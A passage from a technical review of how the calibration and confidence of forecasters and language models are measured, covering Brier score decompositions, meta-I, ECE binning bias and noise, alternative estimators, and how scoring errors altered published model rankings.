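Dimitriadis and colleagues applied the order-preserving split to forecasts of solar flares. A forecast from Trinity College Dublin had a worse Brier score than one from the Korean Space Weather Agency (0.193 against 0.184) but a higher discrimination term (0.052 against 0.035). Its poor score came from miscalibration. Among competing forecasts from a prediction contest, they found that the area under the ROC curve was strongly associated with this discrimination term but only weakly with the Brier score.

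Meta-d' also requires the levels to be in order, because the fitting procedure assumes that higher confidence means stronger evidence. Dayan considers letting the procedure search for the best order, but a scale with $n$ levels has $n!$ possible orders, which is more than three million for ten levels.

### Meta-I is the resolution term of the logarithmic score

One measure from each field turns out to be the same quantity. The resolution term of the logarithmic score is the mutual information between confidence and correctness, as mentioned earlier, and a short substitution in Bröcker's formula shows why. The term is

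$$\sum_k w_k\left[a_k\ln\frac{a_k}{\bar a}+(1-a_k)\ln\frac{1-a_k}{1-\bar a}\right]$$

where $w_k$ is the share of answers at level $k$. The product $w_ka_k$ is the share of all answers that are both at level $k$ and right, which we can write as $P(k,\text{right})$. Since $w_k$ is $P(k)$ and $\bar a$ is $P(\text{right})$, the ratio inside the first logarithm is

$$\frac{a_k}{\bar a}=\frac{P(k,\text{right})}{P(k)\,P(\text{right})}$$

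The same substitution works for wrong answers. Writing $r$ for the outcome, right or wrong, turns the whole sum into

$$\sum_{k}\sum_{r}P(k,r)\ln\frac{P(k,r)}{P(k)\,P(r)}$$

which is the definition of mutual information. Dayan's measure, called meta-I, is the same sum with logarithms to base 2, which give the result in bits.

For Model C, the uncertainty about whether an answer is right (the entropy of correctness) is 0.881 bits overall. It is 0.469 bits among answers with 90% confidence and 0.971 bits among those with 40% confidence, a weighted average of 0.670 bits. Meta-I is the difference between the overall entropy and this average, 0.212 bits.

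Dividing meta-I by the entropy of correctness gives 0.212 / 0.881 = 0.24, so Model C's confidence removes 24% of the uncertainty. In forecasting terms, this is resolution divided by uncertainty, the same step that gave 29% with the Brier score. Model A scores 0 and Model B scores 1.

Meta-I is a resolution term, so it has the same two limitations. Swapping Model C's confidence values leaves it at 0.212 bits, and filtering the test to 90% base accuracy lowers it to 0.093. The normalised version falls less, from 0.24 to 0.20.

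Normalised meta-I and AUROC2 can still agree closely in practice. Cacioli compared four small open models on 5,000 trivia questions, and both measures ranked them in the same order. Llama-3-Base came first, with a normalised meta-I of 0.300 and an AUROC2 of 0.847, and Gemma-2-Instruct came last, with 0.151 and 0.760. The models' accuracies were between 48% and 63%, where the entropy of correctness hardly varies, so dividing by it could not change the order. We shouldn't expect the measures to agree as closely when comparing a model that gets 60% right with one that gets 95% right.

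Meta-I also rises if an observer can really separate answers with an 80–85% chance of being right from those with an 85–90% chance, and reports the two separately. Dayan points out that meta-d' normally doesn't rise in this case, since more confidence levels only give the fitting procedure more detail about the same underlying d'.

### A ceiling on resolution

Murphy's split has no counterpart to the M-ratio. It compares the forecasts with the base rate and with perfect knowledge, but not with what the forecaster could have known. The M-ratio can make that comparison on a two-choice task because the model's answers show how much evidence it had.

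We can therefore calculate the highest resolution that signal detection theory allows for a given d'. Take an observer with a type 1 criterion of zero. When the evidence lies at distance $t$ from the criterion, the chance that the answer is right is $1/(1+e^{-d't})$. An ideal observer reports exactly this chance, so its resolution is the variance of the chance across all answers:

$$\text{Highest resolution}=\int_0^\infty g(t)\left(\frac{1}{1+e^{-d't}}-\bar a\right)^2dt$$

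Here $g(t)=\varphi(t-d'/2)+\varphi(t+d'/2)$ is the density of distances, $\varphi$ is the standard normal density, and $\bar a=\Phi(d'/2)$. Replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic score gives the highest meta-I, which Dayan uses for the version of meta-I that resembles the M-ratio.

| d' | Accuracy | Highest resolution | Highest meta-I (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.014 | 0.052 |
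| 2 | 84% | 0.021 | 0.117 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.013 | 0.114 |

Both ceilings rise with d' at first, because better evidence makes it easier to tell right answers from wrong ones, and then fall, because too few errors are left to find. An observer with a resolution of 0.013 is using all the evidence it has if its d' is 3, but not if its d' is 2.

Dividing the observed resolution by the ceiling gives a kind of efficiency, but on a different scale from the M-ratio. The observer used earlier to illustrate meta-d' had an M-ratio of 0.70. If the two kinds of sentence are equally common, its resolution on "positive" answers was 0.009, against 0.018 for an ideal observer with two levels and the same type 2 hit rate. The same ratings would therefore be 70% efficient by the M-ratio and about 50% efficient by resolution. The second figure is close to the square of the first because resolution depends on the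 squared difference between the type 2 hit and false-alarm rates.

This ceiling also depends on the assumption of normal distributions. In *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition*, Meyen, Göppert and colleagues (2025) calculate how much meta-I can vary among observers with the same accuracy on a two-choice task. At 70% accuracy, an observer whose evidence is always equally strong has a meta-I of zero. With normal distributions and a d' of 1.05, an ideal observer reaches 0.056 bits. An observer that either knows the answer for certain or guesses at random reaches 0.28 bits, five times as much. The corresponding resolution terms are 0, 0.015 and 0.06. Knowledge questions may well be closer to this know-or-guess case than tasks with faint images are, so a ratio above 1 on such questions doesn't necessarily mean that the observer learned something after answering.

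Meyen and colleagues therefore define relative metainformation (RMI) as meta-I divided by the largest value it could take at the observed accuracy, whatever the shape of the distributions. For two equally common options, this maximum is the entropy of correctness minus twice the error rate. In their invented example, a participant gets 70% of 400 answers right and has an M-ratio of 1.8, which looks superhuman, but an RMI of only about 0.5.

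RMI runs from 0 to 1 under its assumptions, one of which is that the observer never prefers the less likely option. But it doesn't separate self-monitoring from skill. An ideal observer with normal distributions has an RMI of about 0.19 at a d' of 1 and 0.52 at a d' of 3. An RMI of 0.4 could therefore come from a skilled observer who uses only some of the evidence or from a less skilled one who uses all of it.

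### What leaves each measure unchanged

The table below shows how the measures respond to four changes:

- **New numbers:** each confidence level gets a different number, but the levels keep their order.
- **New order:** the levels swap numbers.
- **New base accuracy:** the proportion of right answers changes, while confidence on right answers and on wrong answers stays the same.
- **Higher d':** an ideal observer gets better evidence and keeps its confidence criteria and numbers.

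For meta-d', the entry under new base accuracy assumes a type 1 criterion of zero and ratings that fit the signal detection model exactly.

| Measure | New numbers | New order | New base accuracy | Higher d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | Changes | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Squared error on right and wrong answers separately | Changes | Changes | Unchanged | Changes |
| Reliability term | Changes | Changes | Changes | Changes |
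| Resolution term | Unchanged | Unchanged | Changes | Changes |
| Order-preserving discrimination term | Unchanged | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Uncertainty term | Unchanged | Unchanged | Changes | Changes |
| Average confidence on right answers minus wrong | Changes | Changes | Unchanged | Changes |
| AUROC2 | Unchanged | Changes | Unchanged | Changes |
| Meta-I, normalised meta-I and RMI | Unchanged | Unchanged | Changes | Changes |
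| Meta-d' | Unchanged | Changes | Unchanged | Changes |
| M-ratio | Unchanged | Changes | Changes | Unchanged |

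## How do bins and sample size distort the figures?

Models A, B and C each use only one or two confidence levels, so we could read off the accuracy at each level. Token probabilities can take any value between 0 and 1, so two answers rarely share the same one. Researchers therefore sort the answers into bins, such as 80–90%, and compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin. They usually report the expected calibration error (ECE), which depends on the bins and the number of answers as well as on the model.

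### Expected calibration error

With $K$ bins, the formula is

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{N}\,\left|\bar p_k-a_k\right|$$

where $n_k$ is the number of answers in bin $k$, $\bar p_k$ is their average confidence, $a_k$ is the share that are right and $N$ is the total number of answers. An ECE of 0.05 means that confidence and accuracy differ by 5 percentage points on average.

This definition doesn't specify how many bins to use or where to place them. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) uses bins of equal width, and *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2022) describes 15 equal-width bins as the most popular version. The main alternative is to give every bin the same number of answers.

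Some researchers also square the gaps, average them and take the square root. This can change which model looks better. Suppose one model is off by 2 points on 90% of its answers and by 30 points on the other 10%, while another is off by 6 points on every answer. The first model has the lower error with absolute gaps (0.048 against 0.06) but the higher error with squared gaps (0.097 against 0.06). Roelofs and colleagues prefer squared gaps because very poorly calibrated predictions tend to do the most harm.

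### Few bins hide errors

Wide bins can hide miscalibration because overconfidence and underconfidence in the same bin cancel out. For example, Model D might give 85% confidence to 100 answers, of which 95 are right, and 95% confidence to another 100, of which 85 are right. Its confidence is off by 10 points at both levels. With five equal-width bins, all 200 answers fall in the 80–100% bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 90%, so the ECE is zero. Ten bins separate the two levels and give the correct ECE of 0.10.

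Wide bins can also hide information. Ten equal-width bins put Model B's answers given with 98% and 99% confidence together, so its resolution term falls from the maximum of 0.21 to zero. Recalibrating the model bin by bin would replace both confidence levels with 70%, losing their perfect separation of right answers from wrong ones.

With unlimited answers, the binned ECE is never higher than the true calibration error, but it can still be much lower. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, call this difference binning bias.

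### Many bins turn noise into miscalibration

Narrow bins have the opposite problem, because each holds so few answers that its accuracy is partly luck. Suppose a model answers 200 questions with confidences that all differ but lie between 69% and 71%. Each answer's chance of being right equals its confidence, so the model is perfectly calibrated. We sort the answers by confidence and divide them into 15 bins of about 13 answers each.

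The accuracy in a bin varies around 70% with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.21/13.3}=0.125$. A normally distributed quantity lies about 0.8 standard deviations from its mean on average, so the expected gap is 0.10 in every bin. The expected ECE is therefore also about 0.10, although the true error is zero. In general, the noise gives a calibrated model an ECE of about

$$0.8\sqrt{\frac{K\,\bar a(1-\bar a)}{N}}$$

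if the bins are equally filled and accuracy is similar in all of them. With 10,000 answers and the same 15 bins, this is 0.014.

The noise matters less when a model really is miscalibrated. In the next table, confidence stays near 70% but accuracy is lower, so the model is overconfident by the same amount in every bin.

| True calibration error | Expected ECE, 200 answers | Expected ECE, 10,000 answers |
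|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.014 |
| 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.022 |
| 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

When the true gap between confidence and accuracy is 30 points, chance makes the measured gap too small in some bins and too large in others, so the errors cancel. When the true gap is zero, chance can only make the measured gap larger, because an absolute gap can't be negative. Chance therefore inflates the ECE more for better-calibrated models, and a sample of 200 answers is too small to distinguish a model that is off by 2 points from a perfectly calibrated one.

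Roelofs and colleagues found the same pattern under more realistic conditions. They fitted smooth curves to the confidence and accuracy of ten image classifiers, generated artificial data from the curves, and compared the measured ECE with the true calibration error, which they could calculate. For every estimator they tested, the upward bias grew as the true error shrank.

Equally filled bins had less bias than equal-width ones throughout. Many of these classifiers reported confidence close to 100% for most of their answers, so equal-width bins put nearly everything in the top bin and left only a few noisy answers in the lower ones. Because of the bias, when Roelofs and colleagues used the standard ECE to choose among three recalibration methods, they chose the best one for only three of the ten classifiers.

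### Noise in the Brier terms

Noise also inflates Murphy's reliability and resolution terms. In the example with 200 answers, the expected squared gap in each bin is 0.21/13.3, so the reliability term is about 0.016 instead of zero. Measured accuracy also differs between bins, which gives a resolution term of about 0.015. The model therefore seems slightly miscalibrated and slightly able to pick out its errors, almost entirely because of luck. With 10,000 answers, each term is about 0.0003.

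Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, show that on average the reliability term is too high and the uncertainty term is too low, while the resolution term can be wrong in either direction. Luck in each bin's accuracy adds $a_k(1-a_k)/N$ per bin to the resolution term, and luck in the overall accuracy subtracts $\bar a(1-\bar a)/N$ once. With 15 bins near 70%, the additions total 15 times the subtraction. At each of Model B's two levels, the answers are always right or always wrong, so luck adds nothing and the resolution term comes out slightly too low. Ferro and Fricker also show that no version of the split can be unbiased, but they propose one with smaller errors.

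The inflated resolution term makes recalibration look more useful than it is. According to Bröcker's *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* (2011), the usual split gives too optimistic an estimate of the score that a forecaster could reach by recalibrating. By that estimate, recalibration would lower the Brier score in our example from 0.21 to 0.194. If we replaced each confidence with the accuracy in its bin and tested the model on new questions, the expected score would be 0.226, worse than before.

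In the extreme case, every confidence value is distinct and gets its own bin. The accuracy in each bin is then either 0 or 1. The reliability term becomes the average of $(p_i-y_i)^2$, which is the Brier score itself, and the resolution term equals the uncertainty term. Murphy's formula then reads

$$\text{Brier}=\text{Brier}-\bar a(1-\bar a)+\bar a(1-\bar a)$$

which is true of any forecaster and tells us nothing. The ECE becomes the average absolute gap between confidence and outcome, the score that rewards exaggeration, and rises to 0.42 in our example.

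### Variation inside the bins

Murphy's three terms add up to the Brier score only if every answer in a bin has the same confidence. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe (2008), in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, derived what is missing when they differ. In any bin, the average squared error equals the square of the average error plus the variance of the error. The error is $p-y$, so its variance is

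$$\text{Var}_k(p)+\text{Var}_k(y)-2\,\text{Cov}_k(p,y)$$

where the subscript means that we calculate each quantity within bin $k$. The variance of the outcomes is $a_k(1-a_k)$, which Murphy's terms already include. The other two parts are new:

$$\text{Brier}=\text{reliability}-\text{resolution}+\text{uncertainty}+\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}\left[\text{Var}_k(p)-2\,\text{Cov}_k(p,y)\right]$$

If we put all of Model C's answers in one bin, for instance, the reliability and resolution terms are both zero and the three terms add up to 0.21, although its Brier score is 0.15. Adding the within-bin variance of 0.06 and subtracting 0.12, which is twice the covariance, gives 0.15. The formula is the same as Yates's covariance split when there is a single bin, and the same as Murphy's when every level has its own bin.

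Stephenson and colleagues tested this on 4,928 forecasts of whether the sea surface in the equatorial Pacific would be warmer than normal. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.19, but with few bins the three-term sum was up to 25% too high. They suggest including the two extra terms in a "generalized resolution", which changed much less with the number of bins. For Model C in one bin, the generalized resolution is 0 − 0.06 + 0.12 = 0.06, the same as its ordinary resolution with two bins. The difference between generalized and ordinary resolution measures how much information users lose if they see only the bin averages.

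### When the bin count reverses a ranking

The number of bins can change which of two models looks better calibrated. For example, we can compare Model D with a Model E that gives 95% confidence to 200 answers and gets 180 of them right.

| Model | ECE with 5 bins | ECE with 10 bins |
|---|---|---|
| D | 0 | 0.10 |
| E | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Similar reversals have occurred with real models. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) compared image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and found that changing the bin size could reverse the conclusion about whether more accurate models are better calibrated. Noise may explain part of this, since it grows with $\bar a(1-\bar a)$. With equally filled bins, noise adds about 1.6 times as much to the ECE of a calibrated model that gets 60% right as to the ECE of one that gets 90% right.

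Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, compared versions of one small image classifier trained on different amounts of data. The relationship between calibration error and predictive quality reversed when the number of bins went from 5 to 2,000. They attribute this to a flaw in the measure, which can give a model a better score for reporting less informative confidence.

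Their example is a set of $n$ answers whose chances of being right are $1/n$, $2/n$ and so on up to 1. An honest model reports exactly these chances. If each value gets its own bin, the honest model's expected ECE is about 0.33. A model that always reports 50% uses only one bin, and with 1,000 answers its expected ECE is about 0.01. Using ten bins lowers the honest model's figure to about 0.03, which is still worse than the uninformative model's.

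Lu and colleagues remove the incentive by adding up the errors in each bin before squaring them:

$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_k\Big(\sum_{i\in k}(p_i-y_i)\Big)^2$$

If $q_i$ is the true chance that answer $i$ is right, the expected square of a bin's total is $\left(\sum(p_i-q_i)\right)^2+\sum q_i(1-q_i)$. Summed over all bins, the second term is the same for any choice of bins and any reported confidences, so only the first can change, and it is zero when the reports are honest ($p_i=q_i$). With equally filled bins, the measure equals the reliability term divided by the number of bins, so the main change is that gaps are squared instead of taken as absolute values.

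If the model also chooses the answers it rates, it could still improve its score by deliberately giving bad ones. An answer with a 10% chance of being right adds 0.09 to the second part, while one with a 50% chance adds 0.25. Lu and colleagues close this loophole by adding the share of wrong answers divided by $N$.

Changing the number of bins doesn't always change how methods rank. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) compared recalibration methods for models that label every pixel of an image, and their order was the same with 20, 30, 40 and 50 bins. But pixels provide a lot of data to fill the bins, and this range leaves out the small bin counts at which cancellation is worst.

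Language models often state their confidence using only a few round numbers. When *Rescaling confidence* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, the ECE changed by up to about 13% of its value between 10 and 20 bins. Most stated confidences were values such as 90, 95 and 100, so moving a bin boundary shifted many answers at once. We can avoid this by giving each stated value its own bin, if each value has plenty of answers.

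### Letting the data choose the bins

The best number of bins grows with the number of answers. Futami and Fujisawa derived an upper limit on the total error of the ECE, in which one part shrinks as bins are added and the other grows:

$$\frac{1+L}{K}+\sqrt{\frac{2K\ln 2}{N}}$$

This version is for equal-width bins, and $L$ is the steepest rate at which true accuracy changes with confidence. The limit is lowest when $K$ grows in proportion to the cube root of $N$, so with 50 times as many answers, the best number of bins is about 3.7 times as large. Even with the best choice, the limit shrinks only with the cube root of $N$, so halving it takes eight times as much data. In practice, the formula can't give an exact number of bins because $L$ is unknown.

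The order-preserving method of Dimitriadis and colleagues, which they call CORP, chooses the bins automatically. It assumes that true accuracy never falls as confidence rises. The algorithm sorts the answers by confidence and merges neighbouring groups whenever the lower-confidence group has the higher accuracy. This is how it works on six answers:

| Confidence | 20% | 40% | 50% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
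|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After the first merge | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After the second merge | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |

The 40% answer is right and the 50% answer is wrong, which breaks the order, so the algorithm replaces both outcomes with their average, 1/2. The next outcome is 0, which is lower than 1/2, so the algorithm adds it to the group and the average falls to 1/3. The remaining values are in order, so the algorithm stops, having created three groups without anyone choosing the number of bins.

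The last row contains the recalibrated confidences. Their Brier score is 0.111, compared with 0.198 for the original confidences and 0.25 for a constant forecast of 50%. The miscalibration term is therefore 0.198 − 0.111 = 0.087, and the discrimination term is 0.25 − 0.111 = 0.139. They add up exactly without within-bin terms: 0.087 − 0.139 + 0.25 = 0.198.

Dimitriadis and colleagues illustrate the benefit of CORP with rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger. Their graph of one forecast's accuracy against its confidence changed drastically between 9, 10 and 11 bins, whereas CORP gives a single graph.

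CORP still fits some noise, because it recalibrates on the same answers it scores. In our example with 200 answers from a perfectly calibrated model, its expected miscalibration term is about 0.006, compared with 0.016 for 15 bins. It also can't detect a real reversal in the order of the confidence levels, as the swapped version of Model C showed.

Roelofs and colleagues use the same assumption in a simpler way. They increase the number of equally filled bins until accuracy no longer rises from each bin to the next, then calculate the ECE with the last number for which it did. This "sweep" estimator picked the best recalibration method for seven of the ten classifiers. They also tested a debiased estimator, which estimates how much of the squared gap in each bin comes from noise and subtracts it. The debiased estimator was more accurate for perfectly calibrated models, and the sweep was more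 accurate for models with realistic miscalibration, so the better choice depends on how miscalibrated the model is, which researchers don't know in advance.

### Smoothing instead of binning

A tiny change in confidence can have a large effect on the ECE. Suppose a model gives 50% confidence to every answer and gets half of them right, so its ECE is zero. If its confidence shifts to 50.1% for the right answers and 49.9% for the wrong ones, the new ECE depends on the number of bins. Ten equal-width bins have a boundary at 50%, which separates the right answers from the wrong ones and raises the ECE to 0.499. With 15 bins, all the answers stay in one bin and the ECE is still zero.

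Błasiok and Nakkiran (2023), in *Smooth ECE*, replace the bins with a bell-shaped curve around each answer. Their measure, SmoothECE, is

$$\int_0^1\left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_i K_\sigma(t,p_i)\,(y_i-p_i)\right|dt$$

where $K_\sigma(t,p_i)$ is the height at $t$ of a bell curve centred on the confidence $p_i$, with any part that would extend below 0 or above 1 reflected back. Errors at nearby confidences can therefore cancel, while errors far apart can't.

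The width $\sigma$ sets how close confidences must be for smoothing to combine their answers. As *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) explains, the method searches for the $\sigma$ that equals the resulting SmoothECE, so the user doesn't have to choose it. SmoothECE is about 0.02 in the example with 50.1% and 49.9%. For the 200 answers with confidences near 70%, it is roughly 0.03 instead of 0.10, because smoothing combines nearly all of them.

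SmoothECE has the disadvantage of measuring something slightly different from ordinary ECE. It is small whenever a small change to the confidences would make the model calibrated. By that standard, the model with confidences of 50.1% and 49.9% is almost perfect, because changing each by 0.1 percentage points would calibrate it. But a developer could also turn it into a perfect forecaster by recalibrating those confidences to 100% and 0%, and the ordinary ECE of 0.499 reflects that. Błasiok and Nakkiran want smoothing even with unlimited data, because they regard the sudden jumps in ECE as a flaw in its definition.

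*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) also avoids bins by comparing answers with neighbouring confidence levels. Its estimator, rankECE, is meant to approximate the squared version of the true error and also serves as a quick test of perfect calibration.

### Scoring on held-out answers

Binned estimates are inflated mainly because the same answers determine both the accuracy in a bin and its distance from the stated confidence. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, use different answers for the two steps. They divide the answers into five parts and fit a recalibration method on four of them. For each answer in the remaining part, they count $y-p$ if the fitted method would raise its confidence and $p-y$ if it would lower it. They repeat this for each part and average the results.

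Suppose a model is overconfident by 10 points. Held-out answers contribute 0.10 on average if the recalibration method correctly lowers the model's confidence, and −0.10 if it wrongly raises it. The expected average therefore never exceeds the true error, and equals it if the method always adjusts confidence in the right direction. For a perfectly calibrated model, the expected value is zero whatever the method does, but V-ECE rounds negative results up to zero, which makes the final figure slightly positive on average.

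Berta and colleagues tested V-ECE on the predictions of 176 binary classifiers. They kept the real confidences but generated new outcomes from a fitted model, so they knew the true error. Most estimators that fitted and scored the same answers overestimated the absolute error in 69–98% of the simulated datasets. The versions of V-ECE, which used different recalibration methods, overestimated it in 13–34%.

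But V-ECE wasn't clearly more accurate overall. On absolute error, its default version was statistically tied with ordinary ECE using 15 equally filled bins. Its median estimate was 84% of the true value for absolute error and 37% for squared error, which depends on the size of each correction as well as its direction. Estimators that reuse the same answers were also better at ranking models by absolute error. Because V-ECE tends to underestimate the error, it is most useful for showing that a model is miscalibrated, and a low value is weaker evidence that a model is well calibrated.

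### Intervals and sample sizes

A simple way to judge a model's ECE is to compare it with what a calibrated model would get. We keep the model's confidences, randomly mark each answer as right with a probability equal to its confidence, and calculate the ECE of these simulated outcomes. Repeating this a thousand times shows how large an ECE luck alone would produce. Dimitriadis and colleagues use this kind of resampling to draw bands on their graphs that show where a calibrated forecaster's results would usually fall.

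A confidence interval also shows how large the true error could be. In *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error*, Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) build one by pairing answers in the same bin and multiplying their errors, $y-p$. If the model is calibrated, the two errors are independent and average zero, so their product also averages zero. If the model is overconfident by 10 percentage points, the product averages 0.01, the square of the gap. They then derive how much this estimate varies between samples, using separate formulas for calibrated and miscalibrated models. Many researchers instead use the bootstrap, which recalculates the ECE on random resamples of the same answers, but Sun and colleagues found that its intervals miss the true value too often, especially when the true error is small.

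They applied their method to four open language models that stated their confidence on 100 business ethics questions from MMLU.

| Model | ECE with 20 bins | Significantly miscalibrated? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 37.3% | Yes |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 13.9% | No |
| Qwen-3-8B | 9.0% | No |
| Qwen-3-14B | 7.2% | No |

The last two figures are close to what noise can produce. A calibrated model with 70% accuracy would have an expected ECE of about 6% on 100 questions even if its stated confidences fell evenly into just three bins. However, a result that isn't significant doesn't show that a model is calibrated, because a test with 100 questions could easily miss an error of several percentage points.

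In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, detecting a miscalibration of 2 points took more than 10,000 answers, and tests with fewer than 500 answers could reliably detect only errors above 10 points. Ranking two well-calibrated models is just as hard. Sun and colleagues compared two recalibration methods on an image classifier and estimated calibration errors of 1.05% and 1.23%, but the intervals ran from 0 to about 2.3% for one and 2.4% for the other.

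These intervals assume that the test questions weren't in the training data. Sun and colleagues mixed training images into the test set of a classifier that had memorised them, and the estimated error fell towards zero as the share of training images rose. A language model trained on a public exam could look better calibrated for the same reason, and collecting more answers to that exam wouldn't correct the estimate.

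## How do answer scoring, confidence scales and pooling change the verdict?

Before analysing confidences and outcomes, researchers have to decide which answers count as correct, what scale the model uses to rate its confidence, and which questions to pool. A bad choice can reverse a ranking of models, and collecting more answers doesn't correct it.

### One paper in three versions

Cacioli's *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* compares four small open models. It went through three versions in 2026, and its main finding changed each time. Each model answered 5,000 trivia questions and 3,000 questions from another public set at each of seven temperatures (temperature controls how random the text is), for 224,000 answers in total. The study measured confidence as the average log-probability of the tokens in the answer.

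Version 1 ranked the models by M-ratio. On open-ended questions, M-ratio mostly follows the slope that compares the spread of confidence for right and wrong answers. Mistral-7B ranked near the bottom because it had the lowest slope in both question sets. Version 2 dropped M-ratio, and with normalised meta-I instead, Mistral came first.

| Model, version 2, trivia questions | Accuracy | Normalised meta-I | AUROC2 |
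|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Instruct | 42.7% | 0.328 | 0.855 |
| Llama-3-Base | 42.8% | 0.292 | 0.839 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 54.3% | 0.276 | 0.831 |
| Gemma-2-Instruct | 60.0% | 0.143 | 0.747 |

The less accurate a model was, the more informative its confidence was, with a rank correlation of −1.00. Cacioli suggested that this reflects the kinds of mistakes models make, not self-monitoring. A more accurate model no longer makes the obvious mistakes, and its remaining mistakes are near misses, which are harder to detect from confidence.

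The perfect correlation also depended on a small difference in accuracy. Mistral and Llama-3-Base differed by 0.1 percentage points, or about five questions, and swapping their accuracy ranks would have changed the correlation from −1.00 to −0.80. With only four models, a correlation of −0.80 or lower would occur by chance one time in six.

Version 3, released about two weeks later, reported a more basic problem. The scoring program had marked 53% of one model's correct answers wrong, and 26% of another's. It accepted only answers that matched a listed one exactly or very closely, so it could reject a correct name inside a full sentence. After rescoring, the correlation with accuracy was −0.80 on one question set and 0.00 on the other. On the trivia questions, Llama-3-Base replaced Mistral in first place.

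Gemma stayed last, with about half the normalised meta-I of the leading model, and abstention still improved accuracy. In version 2, accepting only the more confident half of the answers (50% coverage) raised accuracy from 42.7% to 70.7% for Mistral and from 60.0% to 77.4% for Gemma. These figures come from the faulty scoring, and version 3 still has some scoring error.

### What a bad scorer does to the measures

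Model C's results depend heavily on which right answers the scorer misses. The model gives 70 right answers, 54 with 90% confidence and 16 with 40%. Suppose the scorer wrongly rejects 14 of the 70.

| Right answers that the scorer rejects | Measured accuracy | ECE | AUROC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 0 | 0.79 |
| 14 at random | 56% | 0.14 | 0.69 |
| 14 with 40% confidence | 56% | 0.14 | 0.91 |
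| 14 with 90% confidence | 56% | 0.14 | 0.63 |

Model C is perfectly calibrated, but in the last three rows it looks overconfident by 14 points. Its AUROC2 can be much too low or much too high.

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, derive the effect of scoring errors that are unrelated to confidence. Let $u$ be the share of answers marked right that really are right, and $v$ the share of answers marked wrong that really are wrong. Their formula simplifies to

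$$\text{measured AUROC2}-0.5=(u+v-1)\,(\text{true AUROC2}-0.5)$$

In the random row of the table, $u$ is 1 and $v$ is 30/44 = 0.68, so Model C's lead over chance shrinks from 0.286 to 0.195. Random errors don't change the order of different confidence signals for the same answers, because the factor $u+v-1$ is the same for all of them. But $u$ and $v$ differ between models, so a scorer that misses far more of one model's correct answers than another's can reverse their ranking even if its errors are random.

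Scoring errors that are related to confidence can also change how confidence methods rank. Santilli and colleagues tested eight confidence methods with seven ways of scoring, using four models and four question sets, and found that scoring errors and confidence are often linked through answer length. Multiplying token probabilities gives long answers lower confidence, and scorers that count the words an answer shares with a reference answer tend to mark long answers down too. Because both favour short answers, the confidence method appears to detect errors when it is partly detecting length.

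With such scorers, a method that used only length was competitive with real confidence methods, but it came last when another language model judged the answers. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) reports that choosing the most favourable scorer raised a length-only method's ranking score from 0.31 to 0.56.

Santilli and colleagues also had four people check each of 450 answers, and language-model judges agreed most closely with the human marks. They recommend using such judges after checking them against human marks on any new task. However, if the same model produces both the confidence and the verdict, its mistakes in the two may coincide and make the confidence look better than it is.

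A link between confidence and scoring errors may help explain Mistral's result in version 2. If the correct answers that the scorer rejected were mostly ones Mistral gave with low confidence, the errors lowered its accuracy and raised its AUROC2, which helps produce an inverse correlation between the two. The correction moved both numbers in the expected direction, raising accuracy to at least 48% and lowering AUROC2 to below 0.847. The drop in AUROC2 could be small, though, so this is only a partial explanation.

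### Confidence values that the model never gave

Confidence ratings can contain errors as well. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) asked 33 models to answer up to 1,500 MMLU questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. The analysis program could not find a rating in 980 of the 1,500 answers from GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and filled in 50 for each. The first version of the Atlas gave the model an AUROC2 of 0.530 and described its near-chance performance as a distinct failure mode. Without the filled-in values, its AUROC2 is 0.800.

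We can reproduce the false result with a rough calculation. The model was correct about 90% of the time whether or not it gave a rating, so we assume equal accuracy in both cases. We also assume that its real ratings were all above 50.

| Right answer's rating | Wrong answer's rating | Share of pairs | Credit per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | Invented | 43% | 0.5 |
| Real | Invented | 23% | 1 |
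| Invented | Real | 23% | 0 |
| Real | Real | 12% | 0.8 on average |

The total is 0.54, close to the published 0.530. Only an eighth of the comparisons used two ratings that the model had actually given. Even the corrected figure may not represent the model well, because the share of missing ratings varied from 59% to 74% across subject groups.

### Round numbers and ties

Models that do give confidence ratings use very few values. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026), a revision of *Rescaling confidence*, tested six models on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. On a scale from 0 to 100, each model's three most common ratings made up between 78% and 92% of its total. No model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values.

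Because AUROC2 counts a tied pair as half, ties at the top of the scale limit how high it can go. Let $r$ be the share of right answers with the top rating and $w$ the share of wrong answers with it. At best, wrong answers with lower ratings lose to every right answer, while those with the top rating can only tie with the right answers that share it:

$$\text{highest possible AUROC2}=(1-w)+\frac{rw}{2}$$

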